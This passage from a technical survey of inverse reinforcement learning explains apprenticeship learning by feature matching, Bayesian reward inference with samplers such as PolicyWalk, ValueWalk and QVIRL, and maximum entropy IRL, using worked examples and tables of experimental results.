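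- In a continuous version of the grid, each move covers 0.2 of the grid's width, with some noise, and only one corner square has a reward. The trajectory algorithm gave reasonable solutions.

These results are encouraging, but the grids suit the method. Their true reward is zero almost everywhere, as in many textbook problems, and the penalty on large rewards favours reward functions of that kind.

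Komanduru and Honorio tested Ng and Russell's program with estimated transition probabilities. They generated random MDPs with five to ten states, estimated the probabilities from simulated trajectories, and checked whether the inferred reward made the demonstrator's policy optimal under the *true* probabilities. Often it did not, probably because the program maximises the total gap and may leave some individual gaps at zero, where even a tiny error can reverse the comparison. Komanduru and Honorio's alternative requires every gap to be at least 1 and finds the smallest reward that achieves this. With enough data, it succeeded almost every time.

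### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng had a different aim. They wanted an apprentice that performs as well as the demonstrator. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that a policy with feature expectations μ has the value w · μ, and that the absolute values of the weights w sum to at most 1. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ the apprentice's. The difference between their values is

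|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first step holds because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and the second because the length of w is at most 1. An apprentice whose feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's is therefore within ε of the demonstrator's value, *whatever the weights are*. This also means that the apprentice copies a bad demonstrator as faithfully as a good one.

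The algorithm looks for such an apprentice as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best of the policies found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the MDP with these weights as the reward.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

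Step 2 does the inverse reinforcement learning by guessing what the demonstrator wants that the apprentice's policies do not yet provide. The limit on the length of w makes this a quadratic program rather than a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves the same problem to separate two groups of points. Here, one group contains the demonstrator's feature expectations and the other contains those of the policies found so far.

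To be sure that the demonstrator is optimal for some weights, an observer would have to compare it with every possible policy. Step 4 greatly reduces this work because the algorithm considers only the best response to each guess, an approach Parr identifies as constraint generation.

When the algorithm stops, it has a list of policies. For any weights, at least one of them does as well as the demonstrator to within ε, but which one depends on the weights. The user can inspect the policies and choose one, or the algorithm can find the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the demonstrator's.

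In the two-state example, suppose that the demonstrator starts in A and tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to leave. With one feature for each state, μ_E = (1.818, 8.182). The algorithm starts with the policy "always stay", whose feature expectations are (10, 0). The demonstrator spends more time in B than this policy does, so the first estimated weights, about (−0.71, 0.71), penalize A and reward B. The best policy for this reward is "always leave", with feature expectations (1, 9).

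Now the demonstrator lies between the two policies. Any weights that favour B make "always leave" better than the demonstrator, and any that favour A make "always stay" better. The largest possible margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. It returns a mixture that chooses "always stay" with probability 1/11 and "always leave" otherwise, which has the same value as the demonstrator for every reward on A and B.

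The apprentice has succeeded, but the observer has learned nothing about the reward. Under the first guess, the demonstrator's lingering in A would be a mistake, and the last weights give both states the same reward. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward, and that their guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations.

### How many demonstrations it takes

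For k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

The proof tracks the distance between μ_E and the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. As long as this distance exceeds ε, each new policy reduces it by at least a certain factor. The same bound holds for the projection method, a simpler variant that needs no quadratic program. At each step, this method moves to the point closest to μ_E on the line through its current best mixture and the newest policy.

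In practice the observer has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Neither bound depends on the number of states, though solving the MDP in each round takes longer with more states. The second bound is very conservative. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, where no policy can earn more than 100 in total, the formula requires about 400,000 demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 5 with 95 per cent confidence.

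Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in their experiments on a 128 by 128 grid. The grid was divided into 64 blocks, about one in ten of which had a positive reward, and 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The apprentice came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, and needed even fewer when it knew in advance which blocks had rewards.

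A program that copied the demonstrator's action in every state it had seen, and otherwise acted at random, needed many more demonstrations. Two others learned one rule for choosing actions in each block. They did better than the copying program at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because a good route requires different actions within a block.

The comparison somewhat favors the apprenticeship learning algorithm, which could plan with the true transition probabilities, while the other methods had only the recorded demonstrations. The features also matched the true reward perfectly. The result is still good evidence that knowledge of the dynamics can substitute for many demonstrations.

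### Five ways to drive

In a second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could use three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection. These are the results for collisions:

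| Style | Collision rate, demonstrator | Collision rate, apprentice | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 | 0 | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

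The last two drivers hit cars equally often, but one was trying to and the other did not care. The collision weight is clearly positive for the first and almost zero for the second. The algorithm could distinguish drivers with the same collision rate because it compared what each driver did with what they might have done instead. A driver who stays in the middle lane hits cars without trying to, while one who keeps returning to the road to hit them could easily avoid them by staying off it.

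Abbeel and Ng observe that the weights generally make intuitive sense but stress that their theory does not guarantee anything about them. They also had no true reward to measure performance against, so they could only claim that the apprentice reproduced each style qualitatively.

### Apprenticeship without a reward

If matching is all that counts, the reward may be dispensable. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, drop the guessing of rewards and compute the apprentice's policy with a single linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a), the discounted number of times the apprentice takes each action in each state. Any non-negative numbers will do, provided that the visits to each state equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere:

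Σ_a x(s, a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ Σ x(s', a') T(s|s', a'), where the second sum runs over all s' and a'.

Syed and colleagues prove that every solution of these equations is the occupancy of some policy. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. The same rule turns a mixture of policies into a single policy with the same value. In the two-state example, the mixture that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns has an occupancy of 0.909 for staying in A and 0.909 for leaving it. The rule converts this mixture into a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step, as the demonstrator did.

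Syed and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known components, with no negative weights. For a driver, the components might be speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The program maximises B, the smallest margin by which the apprentice beats the demonstrator on any component. B cannot be negative at the optimum, because copying the demonstrator would give B = 0. If B is positive, the apprentice is better than the demonstrator under any permitted weights.

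That improvement comes from the observer's assumptions about signs, such as that collisions are bad. Under that assumption, an apprentice of the nasty driver would conclude that its teacher was incompetent. An observer who doesn't want to assume the signs can add the negative of each component to the list. The apprentice then cannot gain on a component without losing on its negative, so the best it can do is match the demonstrator on every component, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

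The linear program is fast. Syed and colleagues compared it with three variants of MWAL, an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire that adjusts the weights over many rounds and solves an MDP in each. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 regions, the program took about 10 minutes to reach 95 per cent of the demonstrator's value, while the fastest variant of MWAL took about 24 minutes. On a smaller grid with 2,304 regions, the program took 11 seconds and the fastest variant took almost 19 minutes.

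MWAL did better with poor teachers, however. Syed and colleagues designed three drivers who were each perfect on one component and mediocre on the other two. They then measured performance under randomly chosen weights:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's value | MWAL apprentice | Linear program apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
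| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but it is weak here. No policy can beat the demonstrator on a component where the demonstrator is already perfect, so the largest possible B is zero. Any policy that does no worse than the demonstrator on all three components is then a solution, and nothing in the linear program favors a good one. MWAL probably does better because it mixes policies that are each close to optimal for some set of weights.

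## Bayesian inference over reward functions

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an agent that keeps returning to one state. From there, it randomly stays put (probability 0.4) or moves to one of two other states (probability 0.3 each). The agent might value any of the three states. A Bayesian observer gives each explanation a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in.

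### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The model starts from a prior, P(R), which is the probability the observer gives to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would act as the observed one did. Ramachandran and Amir use Boltzmann rationality, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

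P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(s, b, R)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Q\*(s, a, R) is the action value under the optimal policy for R. The rationality parameter α determines how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The demonstrator acts at random when α = 0 and approaches optimality as α grows.

The demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the observer's revised probability for each reward:

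P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, and an occasional mistake doesn't rule out the true reward. If several demonstrators have the same reward function, the observer can multiply their likelihoods together.

### One choice at the fork

Suppose the observer at the fork knows that the swamp's reward x is either −2 or −10, considers both equally likely, and sets α = 5. The footpath is worth 0.9 + 0.1x and the ferry 0.5.

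| Swamp's reward | Value of footpath | Value of ferry | Probability of taking the footpath |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| −10 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.047 |

The traveller takes the footpath. The posterior probability of x = −2 is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047), or about 94 per cent.

If the traveller walks again the next day, the probability rises to 99.6 per cent. If they take the ferry instead, it falls to 81 per cent. An observer who assumed perfect optimality would have to conclude from one walk and one ferry ride that x is exactly −4.

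The 94 per cent depends heavily on α. The same walk gives 61 per cent with α = 1 and more than 99.999 per cent with α = 20.

The sum in the likelihood's denominator also matters, because it changes with R. The ferry is worth 0.5 whatever the swamp is like, so a ferry ride would give no information about x if the denominator were left out. When the denominator is included, a single ferry ride lowers the probability of x = −2 from 50 to 22 per cent, because the traveller passed up a footpath that would have been attractive if the swamp were mild.

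### What the priors assume

Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors for different kinds of problem:

| Prior | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Every reward between −R_max and R_max is equally plausible in every state |
| Gaussian | Most rewards are close to zero, and large ones are very rare |
| Laplacian | Rewards cluster more sharply at zero, but a few may be large |
| Beta | Rewards are either high or low, as when a few states are goals |
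| Ising | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

The first four treat each state's reward as independent of the others.

The uniform prior can cause problems, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. After one walk, the probability that x is below −4, where the ferry is the better choice, drops from 30 to 9 per cent, which is sensible. But the probability that the traveller likes the swamp more than the town rises from 45 to 64 per cent. With a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that probability is 16 per cent before the walk and 17 per cent after it. The walk is weak evidence about high values of x, so their probability depends largely on the prior.

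Ramachandran and Amir also suggest an unbounded uniform prior for observers who don't want to choose R_max, but this does not work with the likelihood above. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the posterior would spread evenly over an infinite range and could not integrate to 1.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior for planning problems in which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. But the paper's formula is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones, and it covers only rewards between 0 and R_max. A Beta distribution skewed toward low rewards would fit such problems better.

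The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its probability is proportional to

exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and with this sign convention it must be negative if they are to have similar rewards. H shifts all rewards up or down.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has a key or whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one such fact often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The Ising prior gave clearly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

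### The PolicyWalk sampler

With two candidate values of x, Bayes' rule takes one line of arithmetic. With a separate unknown reward in each of 100 states, there is no formula for the posterior's average. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

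1. Pick a random reward R on a grid with spacing δ, and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random, R'.
3. Compute the action values of π under R'.
4. If some action now beats the one π takes, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy.
5. Divide the posterior probability of R' by that of R. Move to R' with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at R.
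6. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the observer never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. The average of the recorded rewards estimates the posterior mean.

Linearity saves work in step 3 because, as long as π stays optimal, the sampler can update the action values without planning again. In the two-state example, let R(B) = 1. Under the policy "always leave", leaving is worth R(A) + 9 and staying one step longer is worth 1.9 R(A) + 8.1. When the sampler moves R(A) from 0.5 to 0.6, it only has to plug in the new number to find that leaving is worth 9.6 and staying 9.24.

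At R(A) = 1.1, the same formulas give 10.1 for leaving and 10.19 for staying, so "always leave" is no longer optimal. The sampler now has to run policy iteration, which finds that always staying has a value of 11. Small steps rarely change the policy much, so Ramachandran and Amir expect a few rounds of policy iteration to be enough.

A random walk is useful only if it covers the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within an error of ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that the largest allowed reward, R_max, shrinks as O(1/N).

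They argue that this condition is "not really a restriction" because the observer can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But scaling the rewards changes the likelihood if α stays fixed, as it does in the proof. If every reward at the fork is divided by 100 and α stays at 5, the 94 per cent becomes 50.5 per cent. To recover the original posterior, the observer has to multiply α by 100, and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with α.

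The theorem's condition limits how much more probable the data can make one reward than another, and the limit stays the same however many observations there are. The theorem therefore covers only problems in which the evidence is weak. It does not show that PolicyWalk is fast when many observations narrow the plausible rewards to a small set. The proof also wrongly treats the likelihood's denominator as a constant, but the same limit is enough to correct the error.

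### Tests on random problems

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk produced rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Policies computed from those rewards also lost much less value. In a problem with 16 states, the sampled rewards closely resembled the set of rewards that would have led to the observed behaviour.

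The comparison is a little unfair to Ng and Russell's method, which assumes an optimal demonstrator. But the Bayesian method's assumptions did not hold either. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, and the uniform prior did not match the Gaussian distribution of the true rewards. The results suggest that the Bayesian method tolerates moderate errors in both assumptions.

### The mean reward or the most probable one

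An observer who needs a single answer must summarise the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean, which minimises the expected squared error, or the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. The mean also suits an apprentice, because the policy optimal for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss. The most probable reward, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's linear program gives the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and that policy is optimal.

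Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), defend the MAP estimate. They object that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the behaviour, and so may not fit it either. Their example has five states in a row and γ = 0.9. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal in every state. The observer sees the demonstrator choose it once in each state, knows the three middle rewards and has to estimate the other two. The optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the first state, while the optimal policy for the MAP estimate is correct in every state.

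The example is less damaging than it looks. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, the observed policy is optimal only when the last reward is at least 3.9 times the first. Choi and Kim use broad Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards, but they also restrict both rewards to between 0 and 1. This moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, well outside the region where the observed policy is optimal, and five observations are not enough to move the means back into it. The prior still peaks at the true rewards, which gives the MAP estimate a large advantage, although MAP also finds the right policy under a uniform prior, without that advantage.

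Choi and Kim's larger experiments used grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, divided into regions with one unknown weight each. They report that, with the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was consistently better than the posterior mean in both policy value and the accuracy of the weights. On the smaller grid with 36 weights, for example, its policy fell short of the demonstrator's value by 0.16, compared with 2.21 for the mean.

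Their results under a uniform prior contradict this. The MAP weights were further from the truth than the mean weights in every case where they computed both. On that same grid, for instance, the distances were 4.45 for the MAP weights and 3.27 for the mean weights. The fork example shows why. After one walk, a uniform prior on x between −10 and 10 gives a posterior mean of 2.6, but the most probable value is 10 because the likelihood keeps rising up to the edge of the range, so a MAP estimate needs an informative prior to keep it from going to that extreme.

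In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, the mean and MAP estimates of the reward were close but led to different driving. The demonstrator's reward gave a weight of 1 to reaching the goal and 0.1 to driving fast. Both methods overestimated the weight on speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The demonstrator reached the goal in about 20 steps and the apprentice with the MAP reward in 25. The apprentice with the mean reward took 33 because it kept speeding around the track.

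The MAP estimate also takes much less computation, because the observer can follow the posterior's gradient towards its peak. Choi and Kim reduce the computation further with Ng and Russell's inequalities. Each time their program solves the MDP, it stores the policy together with its inequalities. If a later reward satisfies them, the program reuses the stored policy, which made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. However, a single estimate does not show how uncertain the reward is.

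### Sampling without solving the MDP each time

PolicyWalk scales badly because the number of steps grows with the number of unknown rewards, and every change of policy requires more planning. Rawat and Rust note that inference in both economics and inverse reinforcement learning requires solving the MDP repeatedly. In 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still described Bayesian methods as hard to scale and demonstrated only in simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs.

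Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the planning by reversing the calculation. It takes a lot of work to get from a reward to the optimal values, but with known dynamics the way back is a single step. When the reward depends only on the state,

R(s) = V\*(s) − γ max_a Σ T(s'|s, a) V\*(s').

In the two-state example, proposing V\*(A) = 9.5 and V\*(B) = 10 immediately gives R(A) = 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 and R(B) = 10 − 9 = 1. The ValueWalk algorithm therefore moves through the space of optimal values. For each proposal, it computes the reward, looks up that reward's prior probability, and calculates the likelihood directly from the values. It also applies a correction because equal volumes of value space correspond to unequal volumes of reward space.

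These calculations are smooth enough to have a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the gradient to make long moves that it seldom has to reject. To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk this sampler. They measured the seconds needed for each effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent draw from the posterior would give:

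| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with the new sampler | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original. The better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and the reversed calculation for the remaining factor of 24. The speedup does not appear to reduce accuracy, since a statistical test on the nine-state problem found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors.

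That small problem also shows why the dynamics matter. The demonstrator crosses a 3 by 3 grid to a goal worth 10 and never enters a dangerous square worth −30. ValueWalk still inferred that the square was bad. AVRIL, a faster method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, did not use the dynamics and rated the square no worse than most others. When Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL the dynamics, it no longer made this mistake.

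ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to perform about as well as the demonstrator. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) does not use optimal values. It assumes that the observer has demonstrations of other tasks, called training tasks, whose rewards are known. In medicine, for example, doctors' notes may state the goal of a treatment. The method estimates how likely a state and action are under a reward R from what demonstrators did in the training tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose rewards are close to R. This technique is called kernel density estimation.

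Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires training rewards that cover the whole space of possible rewards, but their experiments used two to four. The method is also less accurate when there are many unknowns. On a 5 by 5 grid with 25 separate rewards, it found the goal but got several other squares wrong. It did better when the reward depended on a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features, and the method matched or beat AVRIL when it had fewer than 1,000 observations of the new task. The method is useful where there are training tasks with known rewards, but knowing several demonstrators' rewards in advance makes the problem easier than the usual one.

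*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) introduces QVIRL, the most scalable method so far. QVIRL still works with optimal values but replaces sampling with variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Here that distribution is a Gaussian over the optimal action values, and a neural network supplies its means, variances and correlations. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The Bellman equation takes a maximum over action values, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian that has roughly the right mean and variance.

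Bajgar and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 random 8 by 8 grids with known dynamics and five short demonstrations each. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Returns are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the optimal one:

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Log density of the true reward | Apprentice's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 75.4 |
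| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals contain the true value about as often as they should, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the action values, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is optimal. AVRIL's apprentice policy did worse than a random policy.

QVIRL was also the first Bayesian method to infer rewards from raw pixels. After 20 demonstrations of the video game Pong, its apprentice scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and IQ-Learn 740. QVIRL had no transition model for these games and used observed transitions instead, so the results show that the method scales, but not how well it would perform with known dynamics.

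None of this removes the need to choose α. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with correct and incorrect values of α on demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, it predicted the best action most accurately when α understated the demonstrator's rationality. In general, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. This makes sense, because an observer who overestimates α treats each mistake as stronger evidence about the reward than it is.

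### Do branching routes distort the likelihood?

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the likelihood given by the Boltzmann rule, which compares the actions available in each state. For example, three equally good routes might connect two places, with one leaving at the first junction and the other two sharing a road before they split. The rule divides travellers equally at each junction, so the separate route gets 50 per cent of them and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, and the shares can change. Ziebart and colleagues argue that equally good routes should be equally probable, and propose a model that assigns probabilities to whole paths.

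The choice of model affects the inferred reward. If travellers use the three routes equally, two thirds of them take the shared road at the first junction. A Bayesian observer with α = 5 would attribute this 2 to 1 split to a difference in value of ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14, when there is none. The opposite error occurs if travellers decide junction by junction but the observer uses the path model. Half of them then take the separate route, and the observer would wrongly infer that this route is better by about 0.14.

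Which model is right depends on how people choose. Giving every path an equal share is not always the more natural assumption. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass, it would be strange for the island to raise that road's traffic from a half to two thirds.

An observer can also meet the objection without giving up Bayesian inference, by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood in Bayes' rule with the path model of Ziebart and colleagues and keeping everything else. Choi and Kim did this in their grid experiments, with similar accuracy. The unequal shares arise because Q\* counts only the best continuation after an action, while the path model weights the action by the sum over all the paths that follow it. Choosing one action at a time does not cause them, since the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues also computes action probabilities for each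 state.

For drivers, the evidence modestly favours the path model. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 other trips. The path model's predicted route overlapped with the actual one for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with at best 77.7 per cent for the action-based model. The difference in probability was larger, with the path model making a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the action-based model did.

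## Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood methods

An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations performs as well as the demonstrator, but many policies may match them. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these. They measured randomness by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. The argument goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who reasoned that a less random choice would imply preferences that the evidence doesn't require.

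In the two-state example, the demonstrator in A tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to leave for B. An agent that decides only once, at the first step, and stays forever with probability 1/11 has the same feature expectations. Its discounted entropy is 0.30, because only its first choice is random. The demonstrator's discounted entropy is 1.26, because it makes 1.818 discounted visits to A and each adds 0.69. No policy with that many visits to A can have higher entropy, so the maximum entropy principle selects the policy that tosses a coin at every step.

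Maximizing entropy also has a more practical justification. Suppose an observer has to predict each action, and an adversary may pick the true behaviour from everything that matches the feature expectations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) prove in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that the most random policy matching those expectations minimizes the worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the actions taken.

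### The softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation

The 2010 method measures a policy's randomness by its causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along its paths. To maximise this subject to μ(π) = μ_E, the standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint. For the right multipliers w, the solution maximises

w · μ(π) + causal entropy of π.

The first term is the value of π when the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s). The multipliers are therefore reward weights, and the model describes an agent that collects reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

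Let V_soft(s') be the most reward and bonus that the agent can expect from s' onward. An action is then worth

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V_soft(s').

In each state, the agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise Σ π(a|s) [Q_soft(s, a) − log π(a|s)]. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, which requires Q_soft(s, a) − log π(a|s) to be the same for every action. This common number is also the average that the agent achieves, so it equals V_soft(s). Rearranging gives the softmax policy:

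π(a|s) = exp( Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) )

The probabilities must sum to 1, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a), where the sum runs over all actions a.

The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent uses a maximum where the soft Bellman equation uses the log of summed exponentials. The log of summed exponentials is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that repeatedly applying the soft equation shrinks any error by a factor of γ per round, so the equation has exactly one solution.

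The policy looks like the Boltzmann rule from Bayesian inference, but it uses Q_soft instead of Q\*, so it accounts for the agent continuing to act randomly.

### The likelihood gradient

An observer can reach the same method without mentioning entropy, by assuming that the demonstrator follows the softmax policy and looking for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The log-probability of one action is

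log π(a_t|s_t) = R(s_t) + γ E[V_soft(s_{t+1})] − V_soft(s_t).

Now discount these terms and add them up along a path. With enough data, the next states in the record can stand in for the expectation. Each V_soft then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first. The average over the demonstrations is

w · μ_E − V_soft(s₀).

The first term has the gradient μ_E. For the second, differentiating the log of summed exponentials gives an average of the derivatives of Q_soft, weighted by the action probabilities. Repeating this at every later step adds up the features that the softmax policy is expected to meet. The gradient is therefore

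μ_E − μ(π_w),

observed minus predicted feature expectations. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. At the maximum the two sides match, which is the constraint that the entropy version started from. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives the same equivalence for problems with no fixed end. The log-likelihood above is concave in w, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

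The likelihood version also works when R is a neural network, with the derivatives of R replacing the features. The entropy argument no longer applies, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method still seems to work well.

*A Primer* also warns that observed next states can replace expected ones only when there is plenty of data. Suppose the traveller at the fork walks on 73 days out of 100 and lands in the swamp on 10 of them, rather than the expected 7.3. To match the raw count of 10, a model has to predict walking every day, which pushes x towards infinity. Maximising the likelihood of the actions, which depends only on the 73 walks, gives x ≈ −2 when α = 5. An observer who knows the dynamics can avoid mistaking bad luck for a preference for the swamp by counting the expected outcomes of each action instead of the actual ones.

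### One iteration

The algorithm repeats three steps until the observed and predicted feature expectations agree. In the two-state example, the weights are the rewards of A and B, both starting at zero, and there is no choice of action in B.

1. **Backward pass.** Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights. This needs the transition dynamics, to average V_soft over the possible next states. Here V_soft(B) = 0 and V_soft(A) = 1.80, and the policy stays in A with probability 0.835. The agent has no reward to pursue, so it lingers in the only state where it can act randomly.
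2. **Forward pass.** Start from the initial state and follow the policy forward, adding up discounted visits. This needs the dynamics again, to work out where each action leads. The model predicts 4.03 visits to A and 5.97 to B.
3. **Update.** Add a multiple of the gradient to the weights. The demonstrator made 1.82 visits to A and 8.18 to B, so the gradient is (−2.21, 2.21). A step size of 0.1 changes the weights to (−0.221, 0.221). This step uses only the recorded visits and the predictions, so it doesn't need the dynamics.

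In the next round, the predicted visits to A fall to 2.22. The weights eventually settle at (−0.347, 0.347).

The inferred reward is 0.693 higher in B than in A, even though the demonstrator seems indifferent, leaving A half the time. The difference is exactly log 2, the entropy bonus for choosing between two actions in A with equal probability. B has no such bonus, so it needs a higher reward to be equally attractive. If the observer had listed two actions for staying in B, and the demonstrator had chosen between them at random, the inferred rewards would have been equal. The inferred reward can therefore depend on how the observer divides behaviour into actions.

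### Why random transitions broke the 2008 version

Ziebart and colleagues' original method used the entropy of whole paths, including the states. When each action has only one possible outcome, this gives the same model. Without discounting, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

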